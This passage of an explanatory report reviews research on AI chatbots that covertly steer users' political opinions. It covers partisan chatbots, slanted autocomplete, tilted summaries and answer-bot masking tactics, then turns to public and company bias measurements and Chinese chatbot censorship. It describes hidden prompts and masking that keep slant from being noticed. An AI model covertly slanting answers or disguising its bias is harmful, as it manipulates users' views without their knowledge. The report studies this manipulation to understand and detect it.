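These figures are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, which models ranked outcomes. A coefficient of 0.98 means that the odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral chatbot, and 1.44 means about 4.2 times. Party loyalty did little to prevent these shifts, since Democrats moved right with a conservative chatbot and Republicans moved left on conservative causes with a liberal one. Fisher and colleagues attribute the three missing effects to a lack of room for further change, because Republicans already favoured the conservative causes and even the neutral chatbot moved both parties left on the liberal causes.

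In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it briefly with the chatbot and then submitted a final one. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from schools and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 to veterans and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans with the liberal chatbot added 5.0 points to schools and 3.4 to welfare, mostly at the expense of public safety. In both cases, about 8% of the budget moved to the other party's priorities.

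### Hits and false alarms

After both tasks, participants said whether they thought the models had been biased in any way. Of the 188 people with a partisan chatbot, 101 (54%) answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". That hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of participants without a partisan chatbot who gave the same answers.

Fisher and colleagues do not report how often users of the neutral chatbot raised a false alarm, but the rate can be calculated from their appendix. They count 195 of the 299 participants as correct, meaning that they called a partisan chatbot biased or a neutral one unbiased. Of those 195, 101 had a partisan chatbot, so 94 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot were correct. The other 17, or 15%, raised a false alarm.

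d′ = z(0.54) − z(0.15) ≈ 0.09 − (−1.02) ≈ 1.1

With samples of this size, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5. Even the low end is above the rough estimate of 0.5 for the persuasion version of the bookshop. One likely reason is that the slant was crude. The chatbot's instructions were to act as a radical, and participants saw the slant in several conversations before being asked about it.

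A report of bias from one of these participants multiplies the odds that the chatbot is partisan by about 3.5. Such reports would be right 78% of the time if half of all chatbots were partisan, but only 7% of the time if 2% were.

The question was also an easy test of detection because it did not ask which side the chatbot favoured. A participant who suspected a liberal slant in the conservative version still counted as a hit. Some of the 17 false alarms may have been reasonable, since the neutral chatbot moved people to the left on two of the four subjects.

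### Did noticing protect anyone?

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the bias influenced participants who recognised it and those who did not. They conclude that recognising the bias did not help, but acknowledge that the comparison is correlational and may lack statistical power, which are both serious problems.

Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, but whether they noticed its slant was not random. Some may have noticed because their chatbot happened to be unusually blatant, and their exposure to a stronger slant could hide a real benefit of noticing. Others may have noticed because they already held firm views, and their opinions would have shifted less whether they noticed or not. The participants who judged their chatbot correctly were also younger than the others among Republicans and more often men among Democrats.

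The regression could also fail to show that noticing bias reduces its influence, because Fisher and colleagues scored conservative shifts as positive and liberal shifts as negative, then added a single term for correct detection. Suppose the conservative chatbot moves people by +1 and the liberal one by −1, and noticing halves both effects. Those who notice then move by +0.5 and −0.5. Noticing has lowered the score by half a point in one group and raised it by half a point in the other, so a single term averages the two changes to nearly zero. A proper test needs an interaction term, which lets the chatbot's effect differ between people who noticed the bias and people who did not.

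The cancellation is less complete on the liberal causes, because only the conservative chatbot had a clear effect there. For Democrats, the detection term was −0.31, in the protective direction, with a margin of error from about −1.0 to +0.4. The conservative chatbot's own effect in that regression was 1.52. For Republicans, the detection term was practically zero, with a similarly wide margin. These data are compatible with either substantial protection or none.

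The same flaw affects a more hopeful claim in the paper, that people who know more about AI are less susceptible to the chatbots' bias. Fisher and colleagues use it to recommend AI education. The main supporting result is a coefficient of −0.79 among Democrats on conservative causes. It shows only that self-described experts moved further left on average across all three chatbots, not that they resisted the bias of the chatbot they used.

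### What the slant consisted of

To find out how the partisan chatbots worked, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to authority, repetition and loaded language. All three chatbots, including the neutral one, relied mostly on the same few, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A second, longer list of techniques gave the same result.

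The other set of labels covered framing, meaning which aspects of a question an answer emphasizes. The chatbots differed clearly here: the conservative one focused on security and "the safety of our citizens", while the liberal one talked about fairness and recommended "investing in education and welfare for a more equitable society". Researchers checked only 5% of the labels by hand, and for the techniques they checked only whether the labels GPT-4 assigned were reasonable, not whether it had missed any. They could therefore have missed a modest difference in technique, but the difference in framing is hard to doubt.

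One published conversation shows how this works. A Republican talking to the conservative chatbot asked what multifamily zoning was and, after two replies, decided to support it because it would help people who couldn't afford to buy. The chatbot agreed that it offered more housing options, but added that some people worried about overcrowding, traffic and property values. The participant answered that expensive buildings might not cause much of a problem. The chatbot replied that opponents said even those would strain local infrastructure. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't considered and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing with it.

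The chatbot didn't lie, pressure or flatter in its replies, and it attributed most of the objections to unnamed opponents. A reader would have noticed the slant only by already knowing how supporters of multifamily zoning answer those objections, and people who ask a chatbot what multifamily zoning is generally don't know that.

### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Slanted autocomplete puts its slant into the user's own text, whereas a chatbot's advice is presented as someone else's words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and a hidden prompt slanted the suggestions in favor of social media for one group and against it for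 the other.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned toward the assistant's side. The assistants also affected participants' opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The shifts in opinion were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which researchers usually call small.

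Jakesch and colleagues then asked participants whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view noticed the imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. This grouping is approximate, because the researchers asked about people's earlier views only at the end. Still, the result suggests that people notice slant largely by disagreeing with it. Disagreement is an unreliable sign of slant, since a fair assistant will also suggest sentences that its user dislikes. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so the rate of such false alarms is unknown.

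The question is awkward because it combines two things. A participant could find every suggestion reasonable and still notice that they all favored the same side.

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published a larger study in *Science Advances* with 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone.

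The second experiment, with 1,097 people, was the stronger test because the researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier and could measure how each person changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the assistant now ran on GPT-4. Participants' opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. The suggestions could be direct. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. Yet roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

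### Writing the view yourself

The arguments in the suggestions could have persuaded people on their own. To test this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group in the first experiment a fixed list of the AI's arguments to read before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the arguments alone do not account for the whole shift.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three explanations from older psychological research. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Someone with no settled view on school tests who has just written three sentences in favour of them may conclude that they approve. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having written one thing while believing another, which people can relieve by changing the belief. In biased scanning, writing one side of a case brings its arguments to mind, and they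 are still fresh when the writer takes the survey. In all three explanations, the writers are influenced by their own text, so they have no outside message to distrust. Something similar may have happened to the data analysts who repeated an AI agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions also shifted, which fits this explanation less well. They may have put the suggestions into their own words, which would still count as writing the view themselves. Or reading the suggestions may have been enough, and autocomplete may have shifted opinions more than the list only because its arguments appeared while people were deciding what to say. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

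Users who want to resist this influence can draft first and ask for help afterwards, as Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Science News he does. This can protect them if the act of writing is what shifts their views, but it would help less if exposure to the suggestions is enough, since the suggestions could still sway them during revision.

### Warnings before and after

Because so few people in the first experiment recognised the slant, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would help. Similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

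Science News likens the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Williams-Ceci says it told people specifically that the suggestions were biased, which makes its failure more striking. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop similarly had only a small effect, although a shopper can avoid a labelled book more easily than a writer can avoid a suggestion already on the screen.

This experiment is much better evidence than the comparison by Fisher and colleagues, because the researchers, not the participants, decided who learned about the bias. But its 1,097 participants were spread over several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. The team also wonders whether a warning would work better next to each biased suggestion, while the writer is considering it. A warning that a model is hostile to the reader's own party might also have a different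 effect.

### True summaries with a tilt

The chatbots and writing assistants both argued for a position. A milder and probably more common case is an answer that only reports facts. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions written by GPT-4o, then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

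Shu and colleagues used three AI versions to separate two sources of slant. They call a slant latent when it comes from the model's training without being requested, and prompted when someone tells the model to take a side. For the default version, they asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

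Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, readers of the liberal version 3.67, and readers of the conservative version 3.36. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount, but the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have worked against the model's own leaning and produced less convincing text.

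The unrequested slant had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal one. Only the prompted versions clearly count as deliberate steering, though a reader could not have told the two kinds apart. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the baseline, so if Wikipedia's account of the strike leans slightly to the right, some of the "latent bias" is Wikipedia's own.

Shu and colleagues do not report measuring whether readers noticed anything. Readers who followed the usual advice and checked the summaries for errors would have found none.

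These effects are small, and the choice of events made them more likely. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already hold strong views about them. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure subjects for a similar reason. The results therefore apply best to questions about which people know little. People are also most likely to ask an assistant these questions, and least able to recognise a slant in the answers.

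### The precedent in search engines

Researchers studied the same questions in search rankings before chatbots were common. In 2015 Epstein and Robertson reported what they called the search engine manipulation effect. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, they ran five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, in which biased rankings shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% recognised the bias. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that those people moved even further toward the favoured candidate than everyone else.

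In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) extended the method to single answers, which makes it more relevant to chatbots. They asked Americans to choose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Hardly any of the participants knew the candidates. In the first experiment, the search results favoured one candidate, and some participants also saw an answer box above the results that favoured the same candidate. In the second, the search results were balanced and only the answer box was slanted.

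The researchers measured the shift as the percentage increase in votes for the favoured candidate, which makes the headline figures sound larger than they are. If 50 of 100 people would have voted for that candidate before the search and 72 would afterwards, the shift is 44%, although only 22 of the 100 votes have moved.

| What participants saw | Reported bias | Shift among those who reported it | Shift among the rest |
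|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted search results | 19.7% | 68.8% | 39.5% |
| Slanted results and slanted answer box | 27.2% | 76.9% | 40.7% |
| Balanced results and slanted answer box | 19.3% | 12.5% | 44.4% |

In the first two rows, the people who noticed the bias moved much further than the rest. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people trust computer output so much that they take a visible preference as a recommendation. A more mundane explanation is that some participants read more of the slanted pages, which would have given them both more evidence of the bias and more reasons to prefer the candidate. Noticing the bias would then be correlated with larger shifts even if it didn't cause them.

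The last row shows the opposite pattern. The balanced results gave participants something to compare with the answer box, which may have helped those who noticed the bias to discount it. But that group has only 23 people, so a shift of 12.5% amounts to one or two votes. The paper also gives the share who reported bias in this condition as 12.5%, which does not match its count of 23 out of 119. In the control group, which saw neither slanted results nor an answer box, none of the 58 participants reported bias. This is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

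Epstein and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether anything about the search results had "bothered" them, then searching the written answers for words such as "bias", "skewed" or "slanted". They reasonably wanted to avoid planting the idea, but this method misses everyone who saw the slant and did not mind it, or who described it in other words. It probably lowers both hits and false alarms, so the resulting detection rates are not comparable with the 54% that Fisher and colleagues found by asking directly.

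In a third experiment, 1,138 people asked questions of an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. A single biased answer produced a shift of 43.8%, and six produced 65.8%. When the second of the six answers favoured the other candidate, the shift was still 50.0%, and Epstein and colleagues report that such "masking" reduces awareness of bias to almost nothing. An operator could therefore avoid notice by occasionally giving an answer that favours the other side.

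However, some of those answers contained false information. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* gives an example in which the assistant said that one candidate wanted closer ties with the United States while the other wanted more trade with Russia and China. Participants in the opposite group heard the same sentences with the names exchanged, so at least one group must have heard something untrue. A quick search could have exposed this, but paying attention to framing could not. Real voters can consult parties, friends and newspapers, and many already have an opinion. The experiments show how far one source can move people who know nothing else about the choice, which is further than it could move most voters in an election in their own country.

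### Noticing and resisting

These studies suggest, but do not prove, that noticing bias and resisting it are different abilities. A good reason to expect this is that people who know an answer leans to the right still don't know what a fair answer would have contained. They therefore cannot tell how far to correct for the bias. For example, a participant playing a mayor can recognise that an adviser is conservative without knowing how much schools should get. Resisting bias may depend on identifying what the answer left out, or on delaying a decision until another source supplies it.

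The failed warnings are the best evidence for a gap between detecting steering and resisting it, but someone can read that an assistant is biased and still find each of its suggestions fair, just as most shoppers in the labelled bookshop reported no bias. To show that detection and resistance are separate abilities, an experiment would have to raise people's detection rate and find that the steering still influenced them just as much.

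Such an experiment could randomly assign participants a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. A random half of each chatbot's users would see a note beside the answers warning that they may favour one side and explaining how to look for selective emphasis. The other half would see a note of equal length about something irrelevant, such as privacy. The warning should not include arguments the chatbot omits, because those could change minds by themselves. A further group could receive those arguments, to test whether they help where a warning does not. All participants would give their opinion before the conversation, right after it and some weeks later, and would say at the end which side, if any, the chatbot had favoured.

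If the note raised d′ but left the shift in opinion unchanged, people would be better at noticing steering but no better at resisting it. If the shift shrank as detection improved, better detection would be worth teaching. The neutral chatbot would help distinguish better detection from general distrust, since a note that merely made people distrust everything would also raise false alarms and make them discount fair answers.

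The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the slant moves opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as Jakesch and colleagues found, and noticing the slant halves that effect. The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the note raises the share of people who notice by only 40 percentage points, the number rises to nearly 10,000 per group, though asking for opinions beforehand would reduce it. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, a total of 188 people used a partisan chatbot.

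## When people see political bias in chatbots, are they right?

In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 15% of the people who used the neutral chatbot called it biased. People can also sense a real slant but get its direction wrong. Both errors are more likely among people with strong political views, because they tend to see bias against their own side, even in reports that their opponents find biased the other way. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect and documented it in television news decades before ChatGPT.

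### The same news, biased both ways

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) describes an experiment with 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The students watched 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Christian militiamen had carried out the killings, and the coverage dealt largely with Israel's share of the blame.

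The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Both groups had watched the same tape, so at least one was wrong about the direction of the bias.

Vallone and colleagues found two causes for the gap in ratings. The groups disagreed about what was on the tape. Pro-Israeli students thought 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students thought only 26% were. They also disagreed about what a fair report would contain. A viewer who is sure that one side bears nearly all the blame will find a balanced report too kind to that side. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the tape contained, so both causes seem to contribute.

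The students also inferred the editors' motives from the broadcasts alone. Each group believed that the editors personally leaned towards the other side.

In both groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. People need knowledge to spot an omission, but the facts partisans know best are probably the ones that help their own case. Each group could therefore be right about what the broadcasts left out and still be wrong about the overall slant.

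People do not always see media coverage as biased against their side. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, 66% called the media fair, although 89% of those who saw favouritism thought it went against their own candidate. The researchers later showed Carter and Reagan supporters specific articles about the campaign and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. Few of these participants still cared much about the election.

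### Ten thousand Americans rate the chatbots

In May 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University published a study of how Americans see the politics of AI models. They asked 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Then 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the answers (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

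The raters compared answers head to head and judged whether they were slanted and in which direction. The researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model. Raters had an advantage over ordinary users because they could compare two answers to the same question and did not know which company's model had written either one, so a company's reputation could not influence them.

For 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw it in seven. The raters rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which they rated the most neutral. Some of the slants must have been slight, because Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable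 from neutral.

xAI came second, although Musk promotes its chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings, covering the major models released by late summer 2025. This time raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of all, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. But the raters did not see a left slant in every answer. On the death penalty, they placed the answer from Alibaba's Qwen quite far to the left and the one from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right, and they judged the one from Google's Gemini neutral.

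### Why agreement between the parties counts

The hostile media effect is the tendency of partisans to see fair coverage as biased against their side. It would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right in chatbots, so when they see a slant to the left, their own politics cannot easily explain it. Republicans might see a slant to the left even in a fair answer, so their reports of one are weaker evidence of bias.

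The 1985 ratings show how pooling opposed groups can help. If each rating combines the slant in the material with a pull from the rater's own politics, and that pull is equally strong on both sides, averaging the two groups' means cancels it. The average of 2.9 and 6.7 is 4.8, which is almost exactly fair. But the groups have to count equally. Averaging the 95 partisan students individually gives 4.0, which looks like bias against Israel only because there were more than twice as many pro-Israeli students.

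The 1985 study gives some reason to doubt the assumption that partisanship skews both sides' judgments equally. The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' average than to the pro-Arab students'. Vallone and colleagues warn against treating the neutral rating as accurate, because Americans who called themselves neutral may have leaned towards Israel without realising it. They had no objective measure of fairness to check the ratings against.

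Complaints that users post online have even fewer safeguards against error. Satisfied users rarely post, nobody balances the sample by party, and the people complaining know which company made the chatbot. A thousand complaints from one side may therefore be little better evidence of bias than ten.

Even when both parties agree on whether an answer is slanted, their agreement is only limited evidence of whether it is biased. A Democrat who calls an answer left-leaning may just recognise their own party's position in it and not think it unfair. Both parties can also miss a slant, for example when an answer about trade leaves out a consideration that neither party talks about.

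A second part of the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested whether the ratings respond to the text. When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, raters found the new answers less slanted and better in quality, and Republicans' ratings improved the most. The ratings therefore reflected more than the raters' own politics. On the death penalty, for example, Qwen's original answer called for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while Gemini's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

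However, the neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Raters may have rewarded the tone as well as the content. A company could add cautious words to an answer while choosing facts that suit one side. Hall also sees the opposite risk, that people might read a plain, factual tone as bias.

### Slant without intent or error

The results for Grok are a good reason not to infer intent from perceived slant. Musk has said repeatedly that he wants a chatbot free of left-wing bias, so he presumably did not order the answers that raters placed on the left. Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, is an even clearer case. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, but Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones when the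 Washington Post tested it. When an owner evidently does not want a slant, the most likely source is the training text. Training text could also explain the slant at OpenAI, though the ratings cannot rule out a deliberate choice there.

An answer that seems slanted is not necessarily wrong either. People can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about it, because they weigh mercy, justice and deterrence differently. When a question does have a factual answer, an accurate reply may suit one party better than the other. Hall acknowledges that an answer users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and calls neutrality "not a panacea". Gemini gave an absurd neutral answer in February 2024, which he recalls in *AI's Political Architecture*. Asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, it said that was for each person to decide.

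### What an accusation does to trust

People can call a chatbot biased whether or not it is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured the effect of such claims on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six views that mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed that view with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, in three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' consensus without making anything up.

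Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their own party. Republicans read that the data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right.

Half of those people also read about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party. The facts were all true, but the researchers had picked ones that pointed one way, so each message was itself slanted.

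| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

With samples of this size, the true loss for the strongest message could be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice had practically no effect.

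ChatGPT lost influence over members of both parties after opposite accusations of political bias, even though the model and its instructions were the same. An actual political bias could not explain the loss in both parties. The accusation reduced ChatGPT's influence whether or not it was true, and here it left people more attached to beliefs that most economists consider mistaken. It also slightly lowered their general trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to use one again to challenge their opinions.

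Participants who read the strongest message wrote and argued more rather than disengaging, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign that the message had roused their party loyalty. This may explain why these warnings worked when those in the autocomplete experiment failed. The autocomplete warnings did not accuse the assistant of hostility to the reader's party. The tasks also differed, since participants in this study were defending a view they already held.

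ChatGPT did have a hidden aim in this experiment. The researchers had instructed it to choose arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasion, while participants knew only that they would be discussing the topic with it. The messages made participants suspect a party bias, which the researchers had not asked for, but most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained. Because nobody talked to a ChatGPT with partisan instructions, the experiment cannot show whether a true accusation would have helped people reject slanted arguments while still accepting fair ones.

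### How the companies measure themselves

AI companies have their own tests of political bias, and they define it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. A model fails on even-handedness if it helps one side more than the other, for instance by writing three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic separately counts refusals and answers that acknowledge the opposing view.

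In Anthropic's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, so the conditions were not quite equal.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a broader definition of bias that covers five faults: dismissing the user's political viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. Only one-sided coverage clearly matches this report's definition of slant. OpenAI wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, and scored the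 answers from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, since even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity do not score zero. Fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

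In both tests, the grader is an AI model from the company whose chatbot is being tested. Hall objects that a model may not recognise a bias it shares, that AI grades often differ from the judgments of real Americans, and that the public will not trust companies to mark their own work. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% in a similar test with human graders. Anthropic's grader also ranked two competitors above Claude, which crude favouritism would not produce.

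Agreement between graders is still a weak guarantee that they are right. Two models trained on much the same text could agree because they share a blind spot. Human graders may disagree because their politics differ, and that disagreement helps show how the public will receive an answer. Even the AI graders differ somewhat. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude puts more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers match in substance and presentation.

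### Where ratings and scores disagree

The public's ratings and Anthropic's scores both put Gemini first and OpenAI's models lower. They differ sharply on Grok, which the public placed furthest to the left and Anthropic's test placed second for even-handedness. Both results can be right, because a model might write equally good essays for either side on request yet favour the left when someone asks an open question. A user who never asks for the opposing essay would see only that preference.

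The Washington Post's test in June 2026 shows how much the result depends on the method. The Post put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall to newer models, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings.

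The models had only 30 words for each answer, which left little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed the restrictions one after another. The first row below gives the Post's figures, and the others come from the replication.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
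|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

In its last step, the replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post's test had counted "no" as left-leaning, though most Republicans would presumably say no as well.

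These results also somewhat weaken the evidence from the 10,000 Americans' ratings. According to Schaul, the original study gave the models the same writing instructions as the Post did, such as to use simple language and avoid the first person, but with a higher word limit. The raters may have judged the text correctly, but some of its slant could have come from the instructions. A person using ChatGPT at home without those instructions would have received a different answer.

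The slant persisted under better conditions. The replication also had AI graders check the answers for any preference. They found some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, though most of those presented both sides, and in 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. An answer can present each party's arguments and still side with one of them, so counting only one-sided answers misses a slant that readers may well notice.

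The public's impression of a left-leaning ChatGPT is therefore broadly right about the direction of the lean, but a poor guide to its size or cause. An individual user's complaint is weaker evidence, because the user's politics may have produced it and the answer may have depended on how they asked. A good score from the company doesn't show whether that user is right either. Anthropic notes that businesses building on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy, so a score of 95% for Claude's default behaviour doesn't measure the bias of a campaign's chatbot that runs on the same model.

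## Blocked answers in Chinese chat services

Whether a service has blocked an answer is a question of fact, unlike whether an answer leans left, which depends partly on who reads it. Researchers have long studied blocking on websites, and much of their work concerns China's Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic at the country's border. Their basic method is to request the same page from a network inside the country and from one outside it, a comparison that chatbot users lack. If only the outside request succeeds, they suspect blocking.

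### How researchers measure internet censorship

One way the Great Firewall blocks websites is by giving out false addresses. Before a browser can open a website, it must look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. If the site is forbidden, the firewall sends a forged reply and the page never loads. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes GFWatch, a platform researchers use to track these forgeries. They send lookups from outside China to find which names trigger a forged reply, then repeat them from machines inside China to confirm the result. The firewall often changes the false addresses but takes them from a limited range, so researchers can also recognise a forgery by comparing its address with those already collected.

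The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) makes similar comparisons worldwide. Since 2012, volunteers in 241 countries and territories have run its free software and contributed more than a billion results. The software tests a website by looking up its address, connecting to it and fetching the page, both over the volunteer's own network and over an uncensored control network.

A mismatch between the two does not prove censorship. The volunteer's connection may have dropped, the website's server may be unreliable, or the site may show different pages in different countries. One test in Australia listed the BBC's website as blocked because the volunteer's computer was using a Russian service to look up website addresses. OONI therefore confirms a block only if the network displays a notice saying so or returns an address that censors are known to use. It labels other mismatches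 "anomalies", which include most real blocking.

Repeated tests help separate censorship from accidents. If a site fails the same way every time on the same network, it is probably blocked, while one failure among many successes is probably a glitch. In February and March 2023, volunteers tested Twitter on 228 networks in Russia, and most of the tests showed anomalies, which one person whose page failed to load could not have known.

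Comparing networks works less well for chatbots than for web pages. If one network blocks a web page, researchers can fetch an uncensored copy from another. But a chatbot writes each answer on request, and the company can filter answers on its own servers for users in every country. In that case, switching networks doesn't give researchers an unfiltered answer to compare.

### Comparing the traffic with the screen

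Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded the data that chat services sent to the user's browser and compared it with what a user would have seen on the screen. A service's server sends an answer in small pieces, along with instructions for displaying them. If a filter blocks the answer after sending has begun, the browser has already received some or all of it, even if the page no longer shows it.

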